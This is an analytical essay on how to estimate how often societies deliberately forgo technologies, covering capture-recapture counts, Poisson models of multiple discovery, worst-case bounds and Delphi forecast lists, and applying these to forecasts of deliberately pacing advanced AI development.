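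Chao tested the formula on populations of known size. In one experiment, biologists had put 135 wild rabbits in a four-acre pen and set traps for 18 nights. They caught 76 different rabbits, 43 of them once and 16 twice. The formula gave 76 + 43² / 32, or about 134, while two standard methods that assume all rabbits are equally easy to catch gave 96 and 97.

The formula did less well on Edinburgh's 420 taxis. Chao applied it to 14 sets of data, each from five rounds of sampling, and the estimates ranged from 253 to 691. The highest came from a set in which 78 taxis appeared once and only five appeared twice. An estimate of a lower bound can therefore be far above the true number when very few cases are on two lists.

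Chao recommends at least five samples. For restraint, these could be five separately compiled lists, all coded with the same definition. Suppose they contain 90 different cases, of which 60 are on one list, 18 are on two, and 12 are on more than two. The minimum is then:

90 + 60² / 36 = 190

At least 100 cases would be missing, for a total of at least 190. This estimate depends heavily on the 60 cases that only one person listed, which are also the most likely to be mistakes. If 15 of them are invented stories like Mencken's bathtub ban, 75 real cases remain, 45 of them on only one list, and the minimum total drops to about 131. The estimate will also be too high if two lists describe the same project under different names and nobody notices.

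Estimating only a minimum is reasonable here. Statisticians have shown that different assumptions about how easy the hidden cases are to find can fit the same lists almost equally well but imply very different totals. A strong taboo could keep some cases off every list, and the overlap among recorded cases would not show how many.

### Inventions made more than once

Arguments about inevitability often rely on a different kind of overlap, in which separate people make the same invention. Barnett and colleagues give several examples. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones.

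Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1961 that independent multiple discovery is "in principle the dominant pattern" in science. On this view, discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. According to the historian Brooke, Merton thought others would have made these discoveries too if someone hadn't published first, and he cited scientists' anxiety about priority as evidence.

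If Merton is right, one inventor's restraint changes little, because someone else will soon have the same idea. Barnett and colleagues draw this conclusion about AI systems that can fully replace workers. They say the only real choice is whether to hasten this automation or "to wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

Like the lists of refusals, the lists of multiple discoveries lack a denominator, so they can't establish how often several people have the same idea. The economist Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show only that this can happen, since nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas.

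Clancy looked for studies that do have a denominator. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers submit nearly all their protein structures to a single database, separate teams had independently worked on the same structure in 2.9 percent of cases. Clancy estimates that other people reinvented at most about 8 percent of American patents over the course of a decade.

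Important ideas attract more people. The group of proteins that drew the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical group. Clancy therefore considers an idea that its first inventor drops and that others have a constant chance of publishing each year. If that chance is 2 to 3 percent, the idea is more likely than not to remain unpublished after twenty years, but if it is 10 percent, the probability falls to 12 percent.

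The same assumption lets us estimate how long one person's refusal would delay an idea. At 2.5 percent a year, there is an even chance that somebody else will have published it within about 27 years. At 10 percent, that takes less than seven years.

This partly supports Barnett and colleagues, because they discuss technologies that many people want. A lone researcher who turns down an obviously valuable idea probably won't delay it by much. But some important ideas don't look important in advance, and Clancy thinks these are the most easily lost. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years stuck on a problem that nobody in the United States could help with. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems.

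### A thousand apples

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a simple model of multiple discovery. A thousand blindfolded people each reach for one of a thousand apples, and every apple is equally likely to be the one a person reaches for. The chance that all of them miss a particular apple is:

(999 / 1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.368

On average, about 368 apples go unpicked, another 368 attract one person each, and 264 attract two or more. The number of people who reach for each apple closely follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent chance events happen when each one is unlikely.

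Price's model helps explain why multiple discovery can seem almost universal. Only 368 people have an apple to themselves, while the other 632 find that someone else has reached for the same one. Those 632 might reasonably conclude that every apple would have been picked without them, even though more than a third of the apples are still on the tree.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this kind of model on historical data and summarises the results in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers. In 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in how many people had made each discovery in two collections, Merton's and an earlier one by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. A later analysis of 579 multiple discoveries supported chance as an explanation more than either individual genius or the idea that discoveries are "in the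 air".

Simonton estimated in 1986 that more than a third of potential discoveries are never made, and he called these "nulltons". He concluded that technical progress is far from inevitable, while Merton inferred nearly the opposite from similar evidence.

A researcher can estimate this zero class without observing it by using the Poisson distribution's fixed proportions. Suppose historians know of 180 inventions that two people made independently and 60 that three people made. In a Poisson distribution with an average of λ inventors per invention:

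λ = 3 × (number made by three) / (number made by two) = 3 × 60 / 180 = 1

With λ equal to 1, there should be 360 inventions that one person made and 360 that nobody made.

This estimate is very fragile. Simonton warned that historians may greatly undercount multiple discoveries, especially those involving only a few people. If they missed half of the inventions made independently by two people, the true number of such inventions is 360, λ falls to 0.5, and the estimated number of inventions nobody made rises from 360 to 2,880.

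Simonton also ran six computer simulations with different assumptions about, for example, whether researchers hear of one another's successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of multiple discoveries but different numbers of nulltons. We therefore can't infer how many discoveries people missed from a model's good fit to the ones they made.

Newer data also cast doubt on the Poisson model. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) compares Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's 1,434 with newer data on protein structures and scientific papers. It finds that multiple discoveries are not independent and follow a power law, in which a few discoveries attract a very large number of people. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports many simultaneous discoveries among Nobel Prize-winning papers and takes this as support for Merton. But 30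 of the 64 papers its researchers labelled as simultaneous discoveries were cases where the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

Suppose people favor the large apples, so that 500 of the 1,000 people choose among 100 large apples and the other 500 choose among 900 small ones. On average, fewer than one large apple goes unpicked, but about 516 small ones do. More apples are left than in Price's version, and nearly all of them are small.

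So Barnett and colleagues could be right that people rarely overlook a major technology by accident, even if they overlook most minor ones. If so, chance is a poor explanation for a missing major technology. If many people were looking for it and nobody built it, then probably it didn't work, it cost too much, or people chose not to build it.

### Missed apples and refused apples

The 368 unpicked apples in Price's orchard represent inventions that people missed by chance, without deciding to forgo them. Like the hourglass before anyone thought of it, they belong at most in the denominator of a rate of restraint. It is therefore a mistake to cite Simonton's "more than a third" as the share of technologies humanity has deliberately forgone.

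Evidence of multiple invention also can't show that nothing was forgone. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 apples smell of poison, and everyone who touches one lets go. People still pick the other 900 just as before.

| | Nobody refuses an apple | Everyone refuses the 100 poisonous apples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Picked by one person | 368 | 331 |
| Picked by two people | 184 | 166 |
| Picked by three people | 61 | 55 |
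| Picked by four or more | 19 | 17 |
| **Total picked** | **632** | **569** |
| Missed by chance | 368 | 331 |
| Refused | 0 | 100 |

In both columns, about 42 percent of the picked apples had more than one picker, and the ratios between the first four rows are almost identical. A historian who sees only the picked apples, and doesn't know how many were on the tree, can't tell whether people refused none or a hundred. Simonton's method would correctly estimate that chance left 331 apples unpicked in the second column, but it would miss the 100 that people refused.

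Lists of multiple inventions include a technology only if at least two people succeeded in making it, so they leave out technologies that everyone abandoned. Radiological weapons would be a good example of multiple invention if the three countries that abandoned them had built them independently. They are instead a possible example of multiple restraint, and nobody keeps a list of such examples.

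The argument from multiple invention is therefore much stronger against one person's refusal than against a joint one. If Bell had given up on the telephone, Gray would still have had his design. But a treaty, a funding ban or a shared taboo can discourage all the potential inventors at once. When several people could have built something, all of them would have had to hold back for it to be forgone. That may be difficult, but multiple invention doesn't show that it never happens.

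### Planning searches that can be compared

Capture–recapture would work better on lists that researchers made for the purpose. One team could search cancelled lines in defence budgets and another could search wartime patent secrecy orders, both covering the same country, period and type of weapon. Both teams would apply the same coding rule without seeing each other's results, and a third person would match the cases. The searches wouldn't be fully independent, since a large project is more likely to leave traces in both sources, but they would avoid the worst copying and most of the disagreement over definitions.

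The result could expose overconfidence in either direction. If each team found 40 cases and 35 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be about 46. Anyone who claimed that hundreds more were hidden would need to explain why both searches missed them, perhaps because of a taboo or official secrecy. If only four cases appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 400, and nobody could reasonably treat the known cases as nearly complete. But one more match would lower that estimate to 320, and one fewer would raise it to 533. It would therefore be better to report "probably several hundred" than to add 400 cases to the numerator.

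## Combine the corrections and report a range

The earlier steps give an estimator a definition, a class, a count of cases and a rough idea of how many cases are missing. Some errors in those steps make restraint look easier than it is, meaning more common, more successful or longer lasting, and others make it look harder. These errors might cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect them to.

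### Which way each error pushes

The letters in the table stand for the three rates: (a) technologies forgone, (b) attempts that succeeded, and (c) how long restraint lasts.

| Cause of the error | Rate | Restraint looks | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals left no record, or a taboo stopped anyone proposing the technology | (a) | Harder | Study a random sample in archives; ask experts in private |
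| The compiler looked only for refusals | (a) | Easier | See whether the list includes technologies that went ahead |
| The coder accepts any motive, or a gain that no single actor could capture | (a) | Easier | Recount under a stricter rule |
| The coder counts technologies that never would have worked | (a) | Easier | Ask engineers whether the design was sound |
| The coder assumes that whatever went unbuilt was unworkable | (a) | Harder | Read what people believed when they decided |
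| The class includes inventions that nobody had a reason to refuse | (a) | Harder | Look for anyone who objected at the time |
| The class comes from what frightens people today | (a) | Easier | Rebuild it from old warnings |
| Somebody removed counterexamples after seeing the outcomes | (a) | Harder | Ask for a rule written beforehand |
| The coder splits only the controversial technologies into variants | (a) | Easier | Apply one unit to everything |
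| The coder treats one country's refusal as the whole world's | (a) | Easier | List who went ahead |
| Things that people built rotted away or stayed secret | (a) | Easier | Compare with periods that left better records |
| Inventions that nobody thought of count as refusals | (a) | Easier | Ask who made the decision |
| The story is false, or somebody secretly broke a promise | (a), (b) | Easier | Trace the earliest source; look for inspections |
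| Compilers copied each other, so the estimate of missing cases is too low | (a) | Harder | Compare the lists' sources |
| Compilers used different definitions, so that estimate is too high | (a) | Easier | Recode both lists under one rule |
| People forgot campaigns that failed | (b) | Easier | Search for past campaigns against ordinary products |
| Campaigners chose targets they expected to beat | (b) | Easier | Compare how tempting the targets were |
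| The list has only finished bans | (c) | Harder | Look for bans still in force |
| The list leaves out short restraints, or nobody rechecks weakening ones | (c) | Easier | Look for a minimum length; recheck every case on one date |

Most rows are marked "easier", but counting them doesn't show the direction of the total error, because one large error can outweigh ten small ones.

The same gap in the record can also bias two rates in opposite directions. In the earlier invented world of 2,000 technologies, people tried to stop 50 and stopped 40. Historians might have forgotten some of those attempts.

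| What historians have forgotten | Rate (a) | Rate (b) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 80% |
| 20 quiet successes | 1.0% | 67% |
| 8 failed campaigns | 2.0% | 95% |
| 10 quiet successes and 8 failed campaigns | 1.5% | 94% |

Forgetting a quiet success lowers rate (a), because the technology disappears from the list of refusals. Forgetting a failed campaign raises rate (b) but doesn't change rate (a), because people built the technology and it is still in the class. If historians forget some of each, as in the last row, estimates of how often technologies are forgone will be too low and estimates of how often campaigns work will be too high.

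### A formula for rate (a)

Let k be the number of documented restraints and D the number of documented technologies in the class, including those k. Let m be the ratio of actual restraints to documented ones, so m is 2 if the search found half of the actual restraints.

The true number of restraints is then km. The search missed k(m − 1) of these, and they belong in the denominator too. So:

rate (a) = km / (D + k(m − 1))

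The inputs in this example are invented. A pessimist might accept only 8 restraints, put them in a class of 600 and assume that the search found everything. The rate is then 8/600, or 1.3 percent. An optimist might accept 30 restraints, use a class of 60 and assume that the search found only a quarter of the true number. Adding the 90 missed restraints to both the count and the class gives a rate of 120/150, or 80 percent.

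The next table changes one input at a time from a middle case to show which input matters most. The middle case has 20 restraints, a class of 200 and an m of 2, which gives 40/220, or 18 percent.

| Input | Pessimist's value | Rate | Optimist's value | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documented restraints (k) | 8 | 8% | 30 | 26% |
| Documented class (D) | 600 | 6% | 60 | 50% |
| Missing-case factor (m) | 1 | 10% | 4 | 31% |

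The size of the class, D, matters most, but only because it is the most uncertain. Doubling k, doubling m or halving D would each raise the rate from 18 percent to between 31 and 33 percent, but the pessimist and the optimist disagree about D by a factor of ten and about k and m by a factor of about four.

Both extremes also combine inputs that don't fit together well. A researcher who cuts the class from 600 technologies to 60 will usually lose some restraints as well. If the 30 restraints belong with the class of 600 and the 8 with the class of 60, and m is still anywhere from 1 to 4, the rate runs from 5 to 38 percent, which is wide but much narrower than 1.3 to 80 percent.

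The formula assumes that the search missed only refusals. In the middle case, there are 180 documented technologies that people built. If the true number of built technologies were 360, the rate would be 40/400, or 10 percent, the same as the documented share of 20/200. Whenever a search misses equal proportions of refusals and built technologies, the documented share is already right. So m has to measure how much harder refusals are to find than built technologies, and a researcher can't determine that from knowing only that many refusals are missing.

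### Worst-case bounds

The pessimist's and optimist's estimates are an example of what the economist Charles Manski calls "dueling certitudes", contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that researchers are tempted to make assumptions much stronger than they can defend, because the public and other scientists reward definite answers. If the pessimist publishes 1.3 percent and the optimist publishes 80 percent, readers will probably choose the estimate they already agreed with.

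His alternative is to start with the data and the weakest assumptions available, and report every answer consistent with them. Suppose a researcher lists 200 technologies in advance and can establish what happened to only 140 of them, 14 of which people deliberately gave up. The rate is 7 percent (14/200) if people gave up none of the other 60, and 37 percent (74/200) if they gave up all of them. The range is 30 points wide because 30 percent of the outcomes are missing.

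A bigger study wouldn't narrow it. With 400 technologies and 120 unknown outcomes, the range would still be 30 points wide.

The usual way to get a single figure, here 10 percent (14/140), is to assume that the unknown cases resemble the known ones. Manski says this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially doubtful here because people are more likely to leave records of what they built than of what they chose not to build.

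A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, estimated what share of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 6 April 2020, when only about 0.5 percent of the state had taken a test. With no assumption about untested people, the range was more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable because doctors were mainly testing people with symptoms. Together with rough limits on the accuracy of the tests, this assumption reduced the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent.

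A similar assumption would raise the lower end of the range for restraint. If refusals are harder to trace, they should make up at least as large a share of the 60 unknown technologies as of the 140 known ones. That adds at least 6 refusals, and the range becomes 10 to 37 percent. The assumption would be wrong if most of the unknown technologies were secret projects that went ahead.

The researcher could also narrow the range by studying a random sample of the unknown cases. Suppose they picked 20 of the 60 unknown technologies at random, studied them as thoroughly as David Noble studied machine tools, and found that people had given up 5. Allowing for the small sample, the rate for the whole class would then be about 10 to 21 percent. Twenty such studies could take many years, but they would narrow the range more than adding hundreds of easy cases.

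Some statisticians have thought worst-case ranges too wide to be worth reporting. In 1954 Mosteller, who complained about numerator-only data, proposed with William Cochran and John Tukey that survey researchers allow for the largest error that missing answers could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the errors came out so large. Manski answers this sort of objection by saying that researchers who get a wide range should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. This seems right, and a wide range may still settle a particular dispute. If the range is 7 to 37 percent, for example, anyone who believes that people give up fewer than 1 in 100 such technologies is wrong.

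However, the calculation requires knowing how many outcomes are missing, and nobody knows this for the collections by Kelly, Maas and AI Impacts. Since that number could be large, and the missing technologies could all have been refused or all built, the worst-case range is practically 0 to 100 percent.

### Lists that somebody wrote in advance

The Japanese government has produced a suitable list about every five years since 1971 by asking experts which scientific and technological developments to expect over the next thirty years. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes what became of the 4,320 topics (including some repeats) in the first five surveys. Expert panels classified each topic as fully realised, partly realised or not realised, and discussed the reasons for the failures.

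About 70 percent were at least partly realised. This puts a ceiling on restraint of one kind. Even if people had deliberately forgone every unrealised topic, they would have forgone only about 30 percent of the list. (Technologies that people used and then gave up would have to be counted separately, since they were realised.)

The true share is probably far below 30 percent, because the most common reason for failure was technical. Nobody had managed to make an HIV vaccine, for instance. In the fourth and fifth surveys, another technology had taken over in around 30 percent of the failures. Cases of restraint are most likely among the topics that failed because of a "social problem", such as the disposal of solidified high-level nuclear waste. But the panels gave the same reason for the failure to found an educational organisation for earth science, so a researcher would have to re-examine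 each case.

The ceiling also depends on when somebody checks. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) compares the surveys, each about twenty years on. By then, the unrealised share ranged from 16 percent for the second survey to 36 percent for the first. The fully realised share fell from 28 percent for the first survey to 10 percent for the fifth.

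Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), in *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*, and the Institute for Future Engineering, in its *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), later went back to the topics. The institute's researchers looked for published evidence on the topics they had judged realised, and sent experts a questionnaire about those they couldn't assess objectively. That is a sensible way to evaluate forecasts, but a study of restraint would need to search at least as hard for evidence about the topics that failed.

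The surveys' main drawback is that experts mostly listed things they hoped for, and none of the first five surveys had a field for weapons. One list that does cover defence is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Kahn had only recently moved from military strategy to futurology, according to the funder Coefficient Giving. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. The rest would be few enough to investigate, but Kahn and Wiener, who worked at the same think tank, chose the whole list.

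Researchers can also start from databases built for another purpose. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress, from sources including a database with 135 entries and an earlier set of 21 case studies. It aimed to find technologies whose progress had paused and then caught up, and only then to identify the cause of each pause. This is the right order for a study of restraint too, but the databases would omit technologies that were never built, because they have no progress to plot.

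### A study that could report a range

A small team could do the following in a few years.

1. Write down the question, including the rate it concerns, the period, and how long a restraint must last to count.
2. Choose several classes whose members can be listed before anyone checks the outcomes. One could be a random sample of the Japanese topics, another every technology named in a set of old warnings, and a third the new weapons in a defence ministry's budgets for one decade.
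3. Fix the coding rule and test it on a few cases that won't be in the study.
4. Have one group rate how feasible, tempting and frightening each technology seemed at the time, from documents that don't give away the outcome. Remove the ones that were infeasible or that nobody wanted.
5. Have a second group find out what happened, spending the same number of hours on each technology.
6. Leave a case as unknown if the evidence runs out, and study a random sample of the unknown cases in more depth.
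7. Publish the full list with the codings, so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the rate.

The invented results below show how the team might report the classes side by side, before any deeper study of the unknown cases.

| Class | Technologies | Forgone | Unknown | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected by Japanese experts | 300 | 6 | 24 | 2–10% |
| Named in old warnings | 80 | 12 | 16 | 15–35% |
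| New weapons in defence budgets | 120 | 12 | 30 | 10–35% |

The team shouldn't average the three rows, because they measure different things and the average would depend mostly on how many technologies happened to be in each class. Comparing the rows could be more informative than any single row. In this example, the ranges for expected and feared technologies don't overlap, so people clearly refused feared technologies more often.

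Chance adds further uncertainty if a class is only a sample. If the 80 feared technologies came from a much longer list, the range for that list would be about 9 to 46 percent rather than 15 to 35.

The study would still miss technologies that nobody dared to mention, but readers could see how much of the disagreement came from missing evidence and how much from the choice of class.

### From a base rate to a forecast about AI

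A forecaster who uses such a result has to match it to a specific question about AI, such as whether people will deliberately delay a particular level of AI, and for how long. Asking whether people will forgo AI is too vague, since companies already sell it.

In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports a forecast of this kind, made in December 2026 by the Swift Centre's panel of professional forecasters. The panel gave a 19 percent chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by governments, would cause a delay of a year or more in the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

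How far history should move that figure depends on how firmly the forecaster holds it. Bayesian updating is the standard method for combining a starting estimate, called a prior, with new evidence. One simple version treats the prior as if it were a number of cases the forecaster had already seen:

new estimate = (prior × imaginary cases + delays found) / (imaginary cases + cases found)

Suppose a study finds 20 comparable technologies and establishes that people deliberately delayed 8 of them by at least a year. (The ten-year rule used earlier would be wrong here, because the forecast is about a one-year delay.) A forecaster with a wide prior, worth only 2 imaginary cases, should move a long way:

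(0.19 × 2 + 8) / (2 + 20) = 8.38 / 22 ≈ 38 percent

Another forecaster also starts at 19 percent but has a narrow prior, worth 100 cases:

(0.19 × 100 + 8) / (100 + 20) = 27 / 120 = 22.5 percent

The study should report a range, so the forecaster needs to do the calculation for both ends of it. If there could be anywhere from 2 to 8 delays, the results are as follows.

| Prior | 2 of 20 delayed | 8 of 20 delayed |
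|---|---:|---:|
| 19%, worth 2 cases | 11% | 38% |
| 19%, worth 100 cases | 17.5% | 22.5% |

This gives each old technology as much weight as another case of AI would get, which is too much. If each gets a quarter of that weight, the wide prior moves to between 13 and 34 percent, while the narrow one stays between 19 and 20 percent.

The panel's forecasters presumably knew about nuclear power and biological weapons when they made their estimates, so someone who raises their 19 percent because of the historical record may be counting the same evidence twice. It is safer to write down an estimate before looking at the history, or to use the history as the prior and then update on facts about AI.

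### How much weight history deserves

Maas thinks the historical record should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, but he doesn't claim that restraining AI would be easy or wise. He notes that some earlier projects were easier to drop because they were far from delivering benefits or because a single institution controlled them, and that AI mostly lacks these features. He sees restraint as a backup strategy worth studying.

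His cases should clearly change the mind of a reader who thought that states never give up a promising weapon, but a reader who already put the chance of a year's delay at 19 percent needn't revise that estimate, because they would expect to find such a list whether the true rate were 10 percent or 30 percent.

Barnett and colleagues think the record is a poor guide because AI is so valuable. They expect it to raise productivity in virtually every area, so they think a country that refuses it will quickly fall far behind. They also point out that people build such systems soon after it becomes possible. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

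The case studies from AI Impacts somewhat support this view. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering. He also warns that matching the nuclear record might not be enough, because nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, while a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world.

In the AI Impacts post on regulation, Heninger replies that policymakers don't know that AI will be so valuable. They know only that somebody is telling them so, and people have made similar promises about other technologies. This reply was better in 2023 than it is now. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

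The economic argument is also weaker against a delay than against a permanent ban. Someone could agree with everything Barnett and colleagues wrote and still think a one-year delay is quite likely.

Others prefer to reason from the features of AI itself rather than from base rates. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is an example, although he doesn't dismiss precedent. He writes that the most advanced AI needs a lot of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments considerable leverage. But research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor, and as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the controls becomes more dangerous. This could limit how long a restraint lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

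Earlier technologies offer only loose guidance on these points. A nuclear plant under construction soon becomes obvious, but as Korzekwa notes, a data centre training an AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Heninger adds that AI research is easier to do remotely than other research, and that anyone can send a finished system as software. But he also argues that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain, so few people would have to cooperate.

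The Swift Centre's forecasters also disagreed mainly about specifics, such as how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and how likely the two countries were to make a deal. Partly for this reason, their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two years ranged from 17 to 80 percent. Some thought that existing safety measures might already have caused a month's delay.

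There is also recent evidence that people want to hold back. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They also said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development.

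None of this is a case of restraint yet. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. The step Anthropic has committed to taking on its own is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Slowing down together would need agreement between companies, probably with government help, and eventually between rival states. Still, these statements are about the technology in question and the people who would have to hold back, so they should probably change a forecast more than another dozen historical cases would.

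For a delay of a year or two, the specific evidence seems to deserve more weight than any base rate, since nobody has a good one now. History is more useful as a check on extreme forecasts. A forecaster who uses the details to arrive at a 1 percent or a 95 percent chance of restraint should be able to explain why AI is so different from the technologies people gave up or the ones they built, respectively.

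Whatever the weighting, the forecaster should adjust for each feature only once. If the reference class already contains only technologies with an enormous payoff, it is a mistake to lower the estimate again because AI is so valuable.

### Checking somebody else's figure

A reader who meets a claim about how often people forgo technologies can test it fairly quickly.

- Work out whether the claim is about technologies forgone, attempts that succeeded, or how long restraint lasted.
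- Find the denominator. Without one, the figure isn't a rate.
- Ask whether somebody wrote down the class and the coding rule before looking at the outcomes.
- Apply the definition to a few technologies that people built, to see whether they would have counted if people had refused them.
- Pick three cases at random and trace each to its earliest source.
- Check the date of the count, and what it does with restraints that are still in force.
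- Ask how many outcomes are unknown, and recalculate the rate with all of them as refusals and then with none.
- If the claim is about a new technology, ask what makes the old cases comparable, and whether the forecaster has already used the same history in the starting estimate.
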